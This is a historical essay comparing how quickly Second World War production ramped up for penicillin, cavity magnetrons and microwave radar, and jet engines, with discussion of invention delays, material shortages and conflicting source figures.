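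Flavell-While describes this as a citric acid process, but the American Chemical Society (2008) traces Kane's proposal for penicillin to Pfizer's success with gluconic acid. Either way, Pfizer had relevant experience, and so did other companies. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* describes moulds growing in large vats for gluconic, oxalic and citric acid before the penicillin programme began. The companies could adapt the tanks, the air supply and the stirring, but they still lacked a mould that made enough penicillin while submerged, a way to control the foam, and a way to recover such a fragile product.

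The chemical engineer John McKeen set up Pfizer's first penicillin pilot plant in 1941, according to the National Academies Press. He used shallow vessels and lost whole batches to contamination. When Kane proposed deep tanks, the company's vice-president, John L. Smith, objected that a spoiled 2,000-gallon tank would cost far more than a spoiled flask. The plan would also take tanks away from profitable products, and a rival might find a cheaper process. Smith and the board eventually agreed to the plan.

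Pfizer tested the method in a single 2,000-gallon tank, which produced its first penicillin on 27 August 1943 and was soon making half the company's output. Less than four weeks later, Pfizer bought a nearby ice factory that already had refrigeration. New equipment was scarce, so McKeen searched the surrounding states for second-hand boilers and lifts. The plant opened on 1 March 1944, a little over five months after the purchase, with fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks. (Flavell-While gives March 1943, but that must be a year too early because the pilot tank had not yet run.) Ford, starting from bare ground, had needed about 14 months to complete its first bomber at Willow Run.

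At 50 units per millilitre, one filling of Pfizer's fourteen tanks would contain roughly 20 billion units of penicillin, almost as much as the whole country made in 1943. Assuming ten fillings a month and a loss of two thirds of the drug in purification, the tanks would yield about 66 billion units a month, close to the 70 billion or so that Pfizer was making by June 1944.

### How fast output grew

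American firms made about 800 million units of penicillin in the first half of 1943 and 20 billion in the second. Annual output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944, which matches the "almost 80 times" reported in the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945).

Time reported that penicillin output in May 1944 was 100 billion units, 250 times that of a year earlier. This implies output of about 400 million units in May 1943 and a doubling time of about six weeks. That was faster than the B-17's initial doubling time of 2.3 months, but penicillin started from almost nothing. Between May 1944 and the middle of 1945, its doubling time lengthened to between five and six months.

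Published totals for penicillin production in 1945 differ. The American Chemical Society gives more than 6.8 trillion units, and HistoryNet gives 7.052 trillion. Welch, who ran the Food and Drug Administration's antibiotics division, gives 14,000 pounds, which would be about 7.6 trillion units at the 1,200 units per milligram he reports for that year. The War Production Board's forecast of about 400 billion units a month proved too low.

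But his weights cannot settle the matter. His figure of 29 pounds for 1943 equals about 21 billion units only if the penicillin was pure, and he describes early penicillin as very impure. The best available figure for 1945 is therefore about seven trillion units, roughly four times the 1944 total.

Better yields explain only a small part of the 250-fold rise. Coghill told chemists in June 1944 that Peoria's methods had speeded up production 150-fold. This is plausible if he was counting from 1941, since raising the yield from 2 to 100 units per millilitre and halving the growing time would increase output 100-fold. By May 1943, however, manufacturers had known about corn steep liquor for more than a year. If their broth then contained about 20 units per millilitre, higher yields account for at most a factor of five over the next twelve months, and the shorter growing time for a factor of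 two. The remaining factor of 25 or more had to come from growing much more broth and losing less of the drug in purification.

### Why Britain fell behind

In early 1943, Britain and the United States made penicillin at similar rates. British firms made 25 million units a week in March, and American firms averaged about 31 million a week over the first half of the year. But over the whole year, Britain made 3.5 billion units and the United States made six times as many.

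Britain had started with less industrial help. Two companies turned Florey down in 1940. Kemball Bishop, a London maker of citric acid with commercial ties to Pfizer, was asked for 10,000 gallons of broth in early 1941 but could not supply it. A year later it offered 200 gallons every ten days, and its first delivery, in the autumn of 1942, contained 9 units of penicillin per millilitre. Milk churns for transporting the broth were so scarce that the Ministry of Supply had to make special arrangements. *Alexander Fleming* attributes the slow progress to air raids and shortages of workers and raw materials. Hobday thought the wartime government could not afford a large new factory.

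British firms expanded surface culture instead. Glaxo, which made almost three quarters of the country's penicillin in 1943, adopted corn steep liquor and a strain from Peoria that September. The Ministry of Supply did not arrange for the first British deep-tank plant, at Speke, until 1944. Glaxo's own deep-tank plant, at Barnard Castle, opened in January 1946 and within nine months had made more penicillin than the company's surface plants had in all of 1945. The surface plants, by then obsolete, all closed in 1946.

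Britain lacked deep tanks and a timely decision to pay for them, and this explains more of the gap than any lack of biological knowledge. Oxford had the drug first, and Coghill supplied Glaxo with a better mould in 1943. Australia's experience supports this reading. In mid-1943 its government decided to produce penicillin, and by December a plant using bottles and flasks was supplying troops in New Guinea. In 1944 the plant reached 400 million units a week, less than 2 per cent of the American rate in May of that year. Australia did not have large deep tanks until 1948, after two years of practice with small ones.

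In the United States the main obstacle was at first largely biological. From July 1941 to mid-1943, manufacturers needed a mould that produced well in a tank. Commitment also mattered, because the search was small. The best mould turned up in a market in the laboratory's own city, so a larger effort in 1941 might have found a good strain sooner, though nobody could have counted on it.

From mid-1943, equipment and construction determined how fast penicillin production could grow. Researchers sometimes competed with Manhattan Project laboratories for apparatus, according to MIT Technology Review. Pfizer had to rely on second-hand machinery. Money was a much smaller constraint. The government spent $7.6 million on six plants and private firms spent $22.6 million on sixteen more, which together was about a thousandth of what the country spent on wartime industrial facilities.

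Pfizer's pilot tank produced its first penicillin twenty-five months after Coghill suggested using large vessels. That is an upper limit on the invention delay, because the companies spent part of the time waiting for clinical results and deciding whether to take the risk.

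## Microwave radar and mass production of the cavity magnetron

The cavity magnetron, the vacuum tube that made microwave radar practical, left the laboratory much faster than penicillin did. It took six months to go from its first test to a sealed tube that other firms could copy. The radar sets built around it took much longer.

### Why radar needed ten-centimetre waves

Radar sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. In 1939 Britain's coastal stations used wavelengths of 10 to 13 metres, and its experimental aircraft sets used 1.5 metres. An aerial has to be large compared with the wavelength to produce a narrow beam, so any aerial small enough for an aircraft produced a broad beam. Much of that beam struck the ground, and beyond a certain range the ground echo hid the echo from another aircraft (Redhead, 2001, *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into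 Canada*). At wavelengths of 10 centimetres or less, a small aerial could produce a narrow beam.

No tube then in use could supply enough power at that wavelength. Wireless World's *Radar Technique* (1946) explains that an oscillator had to be small to produce short wavelengths but large to produce high power without burning up from waste heat. The US Navy's klystrons, a rival type of microwave tube, produced about 10 watts, but radar needed kilowatts.

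In a magnetron, a heated cathode runs along the axis of a hollow metal anode and gives off electrons. A high voltage pulls the electrons outward, while a magnet bends their paths so that many circle the cathode. The anode of a cavity magnetron is a copper block with a ring of holes around the central space, each opening into it through a slot. Current surges back and forth around each hole at a frequency that depends mainly on the hole's diameter. Electrons that circle in step with these surges give up energy to them, and a small wire loop in one of the holes carries the power out. Because the block also forms part of the tube's outer wall, it is easy to cool.

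### From Birmingham to Bell Laboratories

John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, settled the basic design in one afternoon in November 1939. Their first tube ran on 21 February 1940 and produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres. It had wax seals, a vacuum pump that ran continuously and a bulky electromagnet.

In April an Admiralty committee hired Britain's General Electric Company (GEC), unrelated to the American firm of that name, to design and manufacture a sealed version. According to *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985), Eric Megaw's team at Wembley replaced the wax with gold rings and shortened the tube to fit a permanent magnet. They also adopted a thick, oxide-coated cathode after the French engineer Maurice Ponte brought one from Paris in May. They used the chamber of a Colt revolver as a drilling jig because it was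 the right size. By August, tube number 12 was producing pulses of about 10 kilowatts.

Sir Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the Air Ministry, led a mission that took magnetron number 12 to North America to trade British secrets for help with production. Bell Telephone Laboratories switched the magnetron on near New York on 6 October. The next day Bell's engineers X-rayed it and found eight cavities where the drawings had six. Megaw, reached by telephone, remembered that he had changed the design and forgotten to revise the drawings. Bell took an order for 30 copies and delivered the first five by 2 December. Northern Electric of Montreal had satisfactory copies by early February 1941.

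| Milestone | Cavity magnetron | Months from decision |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | February 1940, 400 watts at Birmingham | −2 |
| Production decision | April 1940, contract with GEC | 0 |
| First production unit | August 1940, tube number 12 | 4 |
| First sustained volume | 1941, about 170 a month in Britain | 9–20 |
| Peak output | Probably 1944–45, Raytheon at about 2,400 a day | 45–64 |

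The April contract covered development as well as manufacture, so it is an early date to use for the production decision. Using a later date would make the ramp look even faster.

### Copper, cathodes and unstable oscillation

The holes in the magnetron's copper block set the frequency, so they had to be accurate to within half a thousandth of an inch. Pure copper conducts well but is too soft to machine quickly and precisely, so British makers added 0.5 to 1 per cent of tellurium to make it easier to cut.

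Some electrons in a magnetron gain energy from the oscillations and fly back into the cathode. Engineers had expected this constant bombardment to ruin an oxide coating, but Ponte's tube showed that the coating could withstand the impacts and that they knocked out many more electrons. In one later British tube, these extra electrons supplied almost all of the 35-ampere current, and operators could switch off the heater once the tube was warm.

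Unstable oscillation took longer to fix. The current in a ring of eight cavities can oscillate in several patterns, each at a slightly different frequency, and a tube could jump from one to another. John Sayers at Birmingham found that wires connecting alternate segments of the anode pushed these frequencies further apart and kept the tube in the useful pattern. Redhead dates the first six "strapped" tubes to September 1941. Grant, Watts and Thompson, in *Microwave energy generation advances which enabled the development of WWII airborne radar*, date Sayers's improvement to July, perhaps because they count from when he had the idea. In one comparison at the same magnetic field, the unstrapped tube converted 12 per cent of its input power into microwaves and the strapped tube converted 55 per cent.

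Strapping was an engineering change of the kind that stopped Ford's bomber line at Willow Run, but it caused far less trouble. It added a few short connections to a small part and left the rest of the tube much as it was. The Americans and Canadians applied it at once to every magnetron they had in production. The delay in inventing strapping also did limited harm, because unstrapped tubes already worked well enough for ships. HMS Orchis began sea trials with a magnetron radar in March 1941, before Sayers invented strapping.

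### Raytheon's stamped anodes

Raytheon, a small maker of radio tubes near Boston, found a way to avoid most of the precision machining. Raytheon Technologies' *How radars tell the tech story of Raytheon Company* (2022) credits Percy Spencer, the company's chief engineer, who in 1942 proposed stamping the anode's cross-section out of thin copper and stacking the pieces with solder between them. *Velocity Modulated Tubes*, a museum catalogue, says that factory workers die-cut the copper, stacked several discs in a supporting frame and joined them with silver brazing. A toolmaker had to get the shape right only once, in the die. Ford used dies at Willow Run for the same reason, but a bomber needed far more dies than a magnetron did.

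Before the change, Raytheon could make 17 magnetrons a week. Its later output is usually given as 2,400 a day, or sometimes 2,600, but neither figure is reliably sourced. Raytheon Technologies gives no daily rate. The museum catalogue gives 2,400 without citing a record and dates that rate to within a few months of the Tizard mission. That date cannot be right if the company was still making 17 a week in 1942.

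Total production helps to date the higher rate. At six days a week, 2,400 tubes a day comes to about 750,000 a year. Redhead reports an estimate that all North American manufacturers together made well over a million magnetrons during the war. Raytheon therefore probably didn't sustain that rate for much more than a year, most likely in 1944–45. If the rise from 17 a week took two to three years, output doubled almost ten times, once every two and a half to four months. B-17 output doubled slightly faster at first, but only about four times.

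Raytheon's share of the total is also uncertain. The Cambridge Historical Society credits the company with 80 per cent of the radar magnetrons made during the war. But Wireless World puts British production alone at 200,000 or more, and Western Electric's most successful design, the 725A, accounted for at least 250,000 more. Unless Raytheon made many of the 725As, 80 per cent of the wartime total looks too high. Raytheon Technologies says the company was making a similar share by the end of the war, which is easier to believe.

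Raytheon's reported peak of 2,400 tubes a day comes from a different year than the 2,000 or so that GEC and British Thomson-Houston made in all of 1941, though writers often contrast the two figures. In 1941 the two British firms together averaged almost 40 tubes a week, more than twice Raytheon's rate before Spencer's change. If Britain made 200,000 by August 1945, it averaged about 4,500 a month after 1941, some 27 times the 1941 rate, while still machining its copper. Raytheon at its reported peak could have made 4,500 in two days. Stamping probably explains part of that lead, but so does the greater size of American industry.

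### From a tube to a working radar

A magnetron is only the transmitter's power source. A radar also needs a circuit to feed it high-voltage pulses, a receiver, a display and usually a moving aerial. The receiver needs its own weak microwave source, and Robert Sutton of the Admiralty built a small klystron for this purpose in July 1940. It also needs a crystal detector and a switch that protects the crystal each time the transmitter fires through the shared aerial.

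The National Defense Research Committee, which organised civilian weapons research in the United States, set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop microwave radar. About 25 people started work in November 1940, and some expected to finish the basic research within a year and go home. Its first experimental radar worked in January 1941. By the end of 1943 the laboratory had 2,700 employees.

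The Army and Navy placed their first production orders in mid-1941, but no American microwave set was in combat by the end of that year. By June 1943 manufacturers had delivered nearly 6,000 sets built to the laboratory's designs, had orders for 22,000, and were making more than 2,000 a month. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 11,500 radar sets that Cancian and colleagues list for all of 1943, so the two counts probably cover different equipment. The ramp from the first orders to 2,000 sets a month took about 24 months, as long as the B-17 took to reach 100 aircraft a month.

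Much of that time went into preparing manufacturers. By 1942 the big radio companies had more war work than they could handle, so the laboratory had to find other firms and teach them microwave techniques. A maker of car locks supplied waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves. Philco took one laboratory set to full production in nine months by drawing heavily on the laboratory's staff and equipment, and the committee thought this extraordinary.

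### The SCR-584 gun-laying radar

The SCR-584 followed an aircraft automatically and provided aiming data for anti-aircraft guns. An experimental version tracked targets from a roof at the Institute in March 1941, and by the end of the year the laboratory had a complete set in a truck. Wikipedia's *SCR 584 radar* dates the demonstration of the full system, with its electronic gun director, to 1 April 1942, and a contract for more than 1,200 sets to the following day. The first production set arrived in May 1943, 13 months after the contract, about as long as Boeing took to produce its first B-17 under the 1940 order.

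FortWiki's *SCR 584* gives a much larger original contract of 3,825 sets, with 1,275 each from Westinghouse, Chrysler and General Electric. Someone may have mistakenly entered the total, 1,275, once for each company.

The basic invention was complete well before the first delivery. The National Defense Research Committee reports that the production sets were essentially copies of the 1941 truck model. Most of the 17 months between the truck model and the first delivery therefore went into production engineering, tooling, parts and waiting for a contract.

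Even then the sets were not ready for the front. InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584* reproduces an Army laboratory report from August 1943, when the first General Electric and Westinghouse sets were still in approval tests in North Carolina. Investigators at the General Electric factory had found unwanted oscillations in several receivers, which the laboratory proposed to fix with a resistor and a rerouted wire. The laboratory also wanted to test one new set from each manufacturer every month until November. According to Wikipedia, the radar reached field units in early 1944, about 21 months after the contract, and bureaucratic problems caused part of the delay. The August report suggests that ordinary testing was another cause. The services also had to train crews, and in 1943 the laboratory began sending its own people to help.

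### H2S, H2X and the hand-built batches

H2S was a British radar that mapped the ground beneath a bomber, even through cloud. The project lost one of its leading engineers, Alan Blumlein, when a test aircraft crashed in June 1942. Secrecy also delayed the use of H2S, because for a time the authorities would not let aircraft carry magnetrons over Germany in case the enemy captured one. H2S entered service in early 1943, and on 2 February a bomber carrying it came down near Rotterdam. The demolition charge failed, and the Germans recovered the magnetron.

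By June 1943, according to AirVectors, Britain hardly had enough working H2S sets for its own bombers. The US Army Air Forces therefore pressed for H2X, an American version that used 3-centimetre waves for a sharper picture. A British text of January 1945 at the Signals Museum says H2X was made mainly from components of two existing radars. This saved development time but did not speed up factory production, so the Radiation Laboratory built the first 12 sets by hand and installed them in B-17s, which flew to England in late 1943. The British text dates their first operations to October, while the National Defense Research Committee dates them to November. The first bomber with a factory-made set arrived in January 1944, and a year later several hundred aircraft had H2X.

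The laboratory called such batches "crash" programmes. In early 1941 it planned the first, for 15 sets to go in early models of the P-61 night fighter. After Pearl Harbor its model shop took an order for 50 harbour-surveillance radars and finished them during 1942. The most urgent job came at the start of 1942, when German submarines were sinking ships along the American coast. The laboratory converted parts meant for night-fighter radars into submarine-hunting sets and fitted them to ten B-18 bombers, which soon began finding and sinking submarines.

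Hand-building gave the services a few sets while factories were still tooling up. It brought H2X into use two or three months earlier, and crews learned to use the equipment before it arrived in quantity. Early use also showed what needed changing while changes were still easy to make. But hand-building took up the time of scientists who were also designing new radars and advising manufacturers, and 12 aircraft could guide far fewer raids than several hundred. It worked best when a small number of sets was useful on its own, as it was for the ten submarine hunters.

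### Why the magnetron ramp was so fast

The tube was small and needed little metal and no new kind of building. Engineers could test a change in weeks, and GEC got to its twelfth tube about four months after signing the contract. The small size also made it easier to keep changing the product after production began. Ingenium, Canada's national museum of science and technology, notes that each new radar generally needed its own type of magnetron, and American firms developed more than 20 types. Some improvements fitted straight into existing sets. The first American 3-centimetre production tube was unstable and less than 15 per cent efficient, so Western Electric designed the 725A, which plugged into the same place and was up to 50 per cent efficient. H2X used the 725A. CHSI's *cavity magnetron*, a Harvard collection record, puts total production of the 725A at more than 300,000.

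The British brought the cavity magnetron to an experienced industry. When they met Bell's tube experts in October 1940, those present included A. L. Samuel, who had filed a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934. Bell already knew how to join metal to glass and maintain a vacuum, and lacked only a working design.

Countries without that spare industrial capacity gained much less from similar knowledge, even when they had a working tube. The Japan Radio Company had an eight-cavity magnetron producing 500 watts by 1939, before Randall and Boot had built theirs. In 1941 it made an all-metal prototype very similar to the first British production tubes, but never manufactured it in quantity because it lacked factories and material for the magnets. Germany obtained a complete British sample in February 1943 and copied it quickly. By the end of the war, however, it had used its own cavity magnetrons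 only experimentally and had made only a few tens of one 3-centimetre type. Bombing and shortages also hampered German industry, so the comparison is imperfect.

The Americans also received help that the Germans did not. E. G. Bowen, a British radar physicist who came with the mission, stayed on at the Radiation Laboratory and became its main adviser on what a military radar had to do. The Americans could also reach Megaw by telephone when the drawings turned out to be wrong.

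Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, wrote in his diary after talking with one of the scientists that the exchange let the United States "start now two years ahead". This was an impression, but it indicates how much time the exchange may have saved on invention. The exchange also makes the American ramp look faster than the Allied one. Production reached 2,000 radar sets a month about 24 months after the first American orders, which was 43 months after that afternoon in Birmingham in November 1939.

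## Jet engines produced with immature designs and scarce alloys

Britain sent the United States a working turbojet, as it had with the magnetron, and American engineers had their own version running within six months. Making it dependable took much longer. Germany was willing to manufacture a less finished engine than Britain was. It built about 6,500 turbojets during the war, most of which needed an overhaul after about 25 hours. Britain built 745, and its first production model ran for 150 hours between overhauls.

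### How a turbojet works

A propeller loses efficiency as an aircraft nears the speed of sound, and by 1930 research had suggested that this would eventually limit piston-engined aircraft. A turbojet needs no propeller. A compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it continuously, and the hot gas spins a turbine before leaving through a nozzle. The turbine drives the compressor through a shaft, and the jet of gas pushes the aircraft forward.

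Driving the compressor uses up much of the energy in the gas, so an inefficient compressor leaves little for thrust. Frank Whittle, the RAF officer who applied for a British turbojet patent in January 1930, wanted a compressor efficiency of 80 per cent. Whittle's company, Power Jets, reached it only with the last engine it built, according to Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*. Whittle used a centrifugal compressor, a spinning wheel that flings air outwards, which was simple and sturdy but wide. The main German production engines used axial compressors, in which rows of small blades push the air straight back. These made the engine slimmer but had many more parts.

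The combustion chamber had to burn fuel evenly in a fast stream of air. Power Jets tried ten kinds of fuel vaporiser in January 1939 alone. It struggled with the problem until the autumn of 1940, when Isaac Lubbock of Shell tested a chamber that sprayed the fuel in fine droplets.

The turbine blades were the hardest part to make durable. In the German Jumo 004B, gas reached them at about 775°C while they spun 145 times a second. Ordinary steel is weak at that temperature, and the force of the spin slowly stretches a blade until it fails. Alloys rich in nickel, cobalt or chromium hold up better, but Germany was short of all three metals.

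### Dates for three engines

The table compares the Junkers Jumo 004 with Whittle's W.2B, which Rolls-Royce produced as the Welland, and General Electric's I-A, an American version of a Whittle engine. Numbers in brackets are months from the production decision.

| Milestone | Jumo 004 | W.2B (Welland) | General Electric I-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | October 1940, first bench run (−31) | April 1937, Whittle's first engine (−34) | April 1937, Whittle's first engine (−53) |
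| Production decision | May 1943 (0) | February 1940 (0) | September 1941 (0) |
| First production unit | By March 1944 (10) | May 1944, first deliveries (51) | August 1942, two engines delivered (11) |
| First sustained volume | July–September 1944, about 300 a month (14–16) | From May 1944, at most about 60 a month for all British makes (51) | None during the war |
| Peak output | Probably early 1945, above 550 a month (20–23) | After the war, with later models | None during the war |

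The German and British decision dates mark different stages of development. Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, dates the German decision from the minutes of a meeting on 25 May 1943, ten months after the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter first flew on Jumo engines. The British date, from the historian Hermione Giffard, is 15 months before the first British jet flew. Britain's 51 months therefore include development that Germany had finished before its decision. From first bench run to production, the Jumo took about three and a half years and the Whittle engine about six and a half.

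General Electric received the British engineer Whittle's jet engine drawings on 4 September 1941 and one of his engines on 1 October, and ran its own version, the I-A, on 18 March 1942. Whittle later went to Boston to help with bearings that kept burning out, much as Megaw had helped Bell Labs with the magnetron by telephone. The I-A powered the Bell P-59, which first flew in October 1942 but reached only 404 mph in a year of testing. General Electric's much stronger I-40 flew in Lockheed's XP-80 in June 1944 and went into production after the war. By 1945 American firms had built 296 jet engines, according to Mortimer's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*.

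### Designing the nickel out of the Jumo 004

Anselm Franz, who led the Jumo project, set himself an easy target because he feared that a failure would lead Junkers or the German Air Ministry to cancel the programme. For example, he knew that a single ring-shaped combustion chamber would work better than six separate cans, but chose the cans because his team could test one at a time.

He also split the work into two engines. The 004A was meant to run as soon as possible, regardless of its weight or the metals it used. The 004B would apply lessons from the 004A to a design that factories could make in quantity. Design of the 004B began soon after the 004A first ran, so Junkers was working on manufacture while still learning how the engine behaved. After the Me 262's flight in July 1942, the ministry ordered 80 engines for further development and airframe tests.

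In the 004B, Franz's team replaced the special alloys in the combustion chamber and other hot parts with mild steel, which they coated with aluminium to stop it oxidising. The engine eventually contained less than 5 pounds of chromium. It weighed 1,650 pounds, about 220 pounds less than the 004A, and produced nearly 2,000 pounds of thrust.

Turbine blades could not be made of mild steel. Junkers first used Tinidur, an alloy with 30 per cent nickel, and later Cromadur, which had essentially no nickel and relied on manganese and chromium. Neither resisted heat as well as Nimonic, the nickel-rich British alloy, so the designers made the blades hollow, from folded sheet metal, and cooled them with air from the compressor. *What is technical success?* (Giffard, 2018) points out that the first 004Bs did not have these blades. The hollow blades saved metal, but *Descripion of Junkers .004 (203)*,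 an Allied intelligence report, records a belief that they were inferior to solid ones.

German metallurgists never found a nickel-free alloy as good as Nimonic, but the Air Ministry could still go ahead because it had lowered its requirement for engine life. It had expected aircraft engines to run for 100 hours between overhauls. In 1942 an investigation found that a Messerschmitt Bf 109 on the Eastern Front lasted an average of 65 hours before it was lost or damaged beyond repair, and a Focke-Wulf Fw 190 in the West only 25, so much of their engines' durability was wasted. A turbine that lasted 25 hours would have been useless to an airline, but it was acceptable to an air force losing aircraft at that rate. The lower requirement shortened Germany's invention delay but meant changing engines frequently.

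### The blades that broke at full speed

In May 1943, the ministry's head of engine development told Erhard Milch, who ran Luftwaffe procurement, that the Jumo was "technically more mature than any aero-engine", but its turbine blades began to break that summer.

A turbine blade vibrates most easily at its natural frequency. Each of the Jumo's six combustion cans gave a passing blade a small push, so at 9,000 revolutions a minute a blade received 900 pushes a second. Three struts behind the turbine reinforced the same rhythm. The 004A's blades had a natural frequency too high for the engine to excite at its normal speeds. But the 004B ran slightly faster, and its hotter blades had a lower natural frequency, so the pushes matched that frequency near full speed.

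Franz's team tried to find the blades' natural frequency by having a professional musician stroke them with a violin bow and listen to the note. In December 1943 the impatient ministry called experts to the Junkers works at Dessau. Many of them blamed flaws in the metal, its grain size or loose manufacturing tolerances, but Max Bentele, a vibration specialist from the rival Heinkel-Hirth company, identified the cans and struts as the cause. Junkers made the blades more tapered and 1 millimetre shorter, which raised their natural frequency, and cut the engine's maximum speed to 8,700 revolutions a minute.

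This is one of the clearest invention delays in the wartime ramps. It lasted about half a year, and the remedy needed no new alloy, machine or building. Germany already had someone who could diagnose the fault, so calling Bentele earlier might have saved several months. Volume production might not have started that much sooner, because factories also had to be ready. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), Germany was already building factories for the 004B before anyone had tested it. This concurrency, which the Americans also used for the B-29, allowed some of the investigation to overlap with construction.

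### German output and forced labour

Junkers produced 234 Jumo 004Bs in the second quarter of 1944 and 894 in the third. Output doubled about every seven weeks, close to penicillin's fastest rate and somewhat faster than the B-17's first doublings. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates full production to March 1944, while the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet* says large-scale production began only in late 1944. The later date fits the quarterly figures better, since 234 engines in three months is fewer than 80 a month.

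Published production totals for the Jumo 004 range from about 5,000 to 8,000. The highest is probably wrong, because total German turbojet production, including BMW's, is put at almost 6,500. If the Jumo 004 total was 5,000 to 6,000, and Junkers had built a little over 1,100 by the end of September 1944, it must have averaged roughly 550 to 700 a month over the last seven months of the war. Its managers calculated that they could reach 5,000 a month by September 1945, but they assumed a supply of workers and materials that a collapsing country was unlikely to provide.

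Counting from March 1944, the Jumo's ramp had lasted 14 months and was still under way when Germany surrendered. *Statistical parameters in planning aero-engine production*, a postwar British report, found that engine makers needed about 18 months to reach their planned peak rate. The Jumo's production therefore did not obviously grow more slowly than that of later engines made in peacetime.

Spare capacity explains much of the growth. From October 1943 the Luftwaffe increasingly concentrated its buying on fighters, and in the second and third quarters of 1944 Junkers lost contracts worth almost 1.6 billion marks. The company moved most of its workers to the jet engine, although they had to learn a new product. A new engine maker would not have had such a workforce.

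Junkers also relied on forced labour. In May 1944 parts of the company moved into the northern tunnels of the Mittelwerk, an underground factory in the Harz mountains where prisoners were already building V-2 rockets. Serial production of the 004B began there at the end of September. The Deutsches Museum's *Turbojet engine* puts the underground output at about 2,400 engines, or between two fifths and a half of all Jumo 004s. It states that at least 20,000 prisoners died as a result of the Mittelwerk project, from abuse, illness and inhumane living and working conditions. That toll includes deaths from work on the tunnels and the rockets.

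Until the summer of 1944, there were too few engines for a large force of Me 262 jets, regardless of Hitler's orders. Each aircraft needed two, so the second quarter's output could equip at most 117, with no spares. Writers often blame Hitler, who ordered the fighter converted into a bomber before reversing himself. Air & Space Forces Magazine accepts that explanation and says the later problem was a shortage of aircraft, which is plausible for the autumn, when engines had become plentiful.

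### The British path through Rover and Rolls-Royce

Britain committed itself early but cautiously. The government agreed in July 1939 to pay for all future work at Power Jets, as The Spectator (1951) recounts. Power Jets had only 134 employees at the end of 1940 and no experience of mass production. After Whittle's engine flew in May 1941, the production contract went to Rover, a car maker.

The government let Rover alter the design without Whittle's approval. According to McCutcheon (2025) in *The Rolls-Royce Derwent Mk.1*, Whittle thought many of the changes unsound and the work poor, and relations became bitter. One of Rover's engines produced 1,510 pounds of thrust on test in December 1941, close to the final production rating of 1,600. But two early Rover engines fitted to a Gloster Meteor fighter for taxi trials in July 1942 were unreliable and too weak to get it off the ground.

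Rolls-Royce ended the quarrel by taking over the jet work from Rover. Late in 1942 its head, Ernest Hives, met Rover's S. B. Wilkes in a pub and offered a tank-engine factory in Nottingham in exchange, and they agreed on the spot. The Meteor flew with Welland engines in June 1943, production began in October, and squadrons received their first aircraft in July 1944.

Rolls-Royce began production about ten months after taking over the work from Rover. Before that, the project had gone more than two and a half years without a production engine. This comparison somewhat overstates Rolls-Royce's achievement, because it inherited Rover's improvements and had better blade alloys, which had become available in 1942. Still, it had skills that Power Jets and Rover lacked. Designers and production engineers need to learn from each other quickly, but Power Jets designed the engine and another firm manufactured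 it, so the lessons had to pass between two companies that distrusted each other.

The Air Ministry and the Ministry of Aircraft Production also had little reason to hurry. Britain's piston engines were good, and officials supported the jet only as long as it did not interfere with them. They gave the first experimental airframe to Gloster partly because that company had no crucial war work, and the project still had low priority in 1943. Budrass argues that the British effort gained momentum only after the Allies encountered German jets. Britain's output of 745 engines therefore reflects a choice and is weak evidence of how many it could have made.

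Even Rolls-Royce could not use every improvement at once. Its engineers thought they could raise the Welland's airflow by 40 per cent, but they had to reuse casings already made for the Welland to get its successor, the Derwent, into production quickly, and thrust rose by only 25 per cent.

### Was the German engine a cheap substitute?

*Making Jet Engines in World War II* (Giffard, 2016) argues that Germany made more jet engines than any other country largely because they could replace piston engines, which were more expensive. In Giffard's account, German industry had failed to develop better piston fighters and lacked the resources to build enough of its existing ones. The jet engine used less labour and less scarce metal, and unskilled prisoners could make it. The ministry therefore put it into production before it was reliable, knowingly sacrificing quality and even safety to get more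 engines sooner.

Budrass rejects this view and sees the 004B as a serious design made for local materials and a deliberately short life. He points out that in February 1939 the ministry was planning to spend some 25 million marks on rocket engines and turbojets over the next two years. Junkers put its development costs at 15.2 million marks by late 1944, or about £1.4 million, slightly more than the £1.3 million that Power Jets received between 1939 and the end of 1943. German designers also had a technical reason to want jets. In 1938 Willy Messerschmitt told the ministry he would not use a planned 2,350-horsepower piston engine in his fighters even if he had it, because drag would waste the extra power at high speed.

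Giffard replied that she never called the engineering poor. By "ersatz" she meant a substitute known to be worse than existing piston engines in some important respects. The disagreement is therefore mainly about why Germany chose the jet, and the evidence on durability and cost is only indirectly relevant.

Russell's review, also titled *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, cites Giffard's comparison of 25 hours between overhauls for the Jumo with 150 for the Welland, and her estimate that about a third of the German engines never entered service because of quality problems. The 25-hour limit may have been partly a precaution. Notes on Allied interviews with Franz, in *Sites visited about May 19 the 1945*, say that the engine needed an overhaul at that point for a metallurgical test of the turbine. Engines that failed inspection were scrapped, but those that passed could presumably fly again.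 Poor quality may not explain every unused engine, since about 1,400 Me 262s needed only 2,800 engines at a time and many others must have been spares or in transit.

The labour figures are uncertain. The usual comparison is 700 hours for a Jumo 004 and 3,000 for a piston engine. Lower figures of 375 hours for the Jumo and 1,400 for the BMW 801 piston engine are also cited. These include assembly and shipping, so a narrower definition does not obviously explain why they are lower. They may come from later in the ramp, when workers had more practice, or leave out parts bought from suppliers. The 3,000-hour figure also seems high for a fighter engine, because Giffard based it on bomber engines. She reports that some BMW piston engines took only 1,250 hours by the end of the war.

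| Engine | Labour hours to build | Assumed hours between overhauls | Labour hours per hour of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumo 004, usual figure | 700 | 25 | 28 |
| Jumo 004, low figure | 375 | 25 | 15 |
| Piston engine, usual figure | 3,000 | 100 | 30 |
| BMW piston engine, late war | 1,250 | 100 | 12.5 |

The last column divides the labour to build an engine by its running time before the first overhaul, using the old German standard of 100 hours for piston engines. By this measure the jet had no labour advantage. An Me 262 also needed two engines, which at 700 hours of labour each took slightly more work to build than one late BMW. The jet saved labour only if the aircraft was likely to be lost before a piston engine had worn out, which was often true in the West. Budrass's evidence about short aircraft lives therefore supports Giffard's economic argument, although he uses it to defend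 the design.

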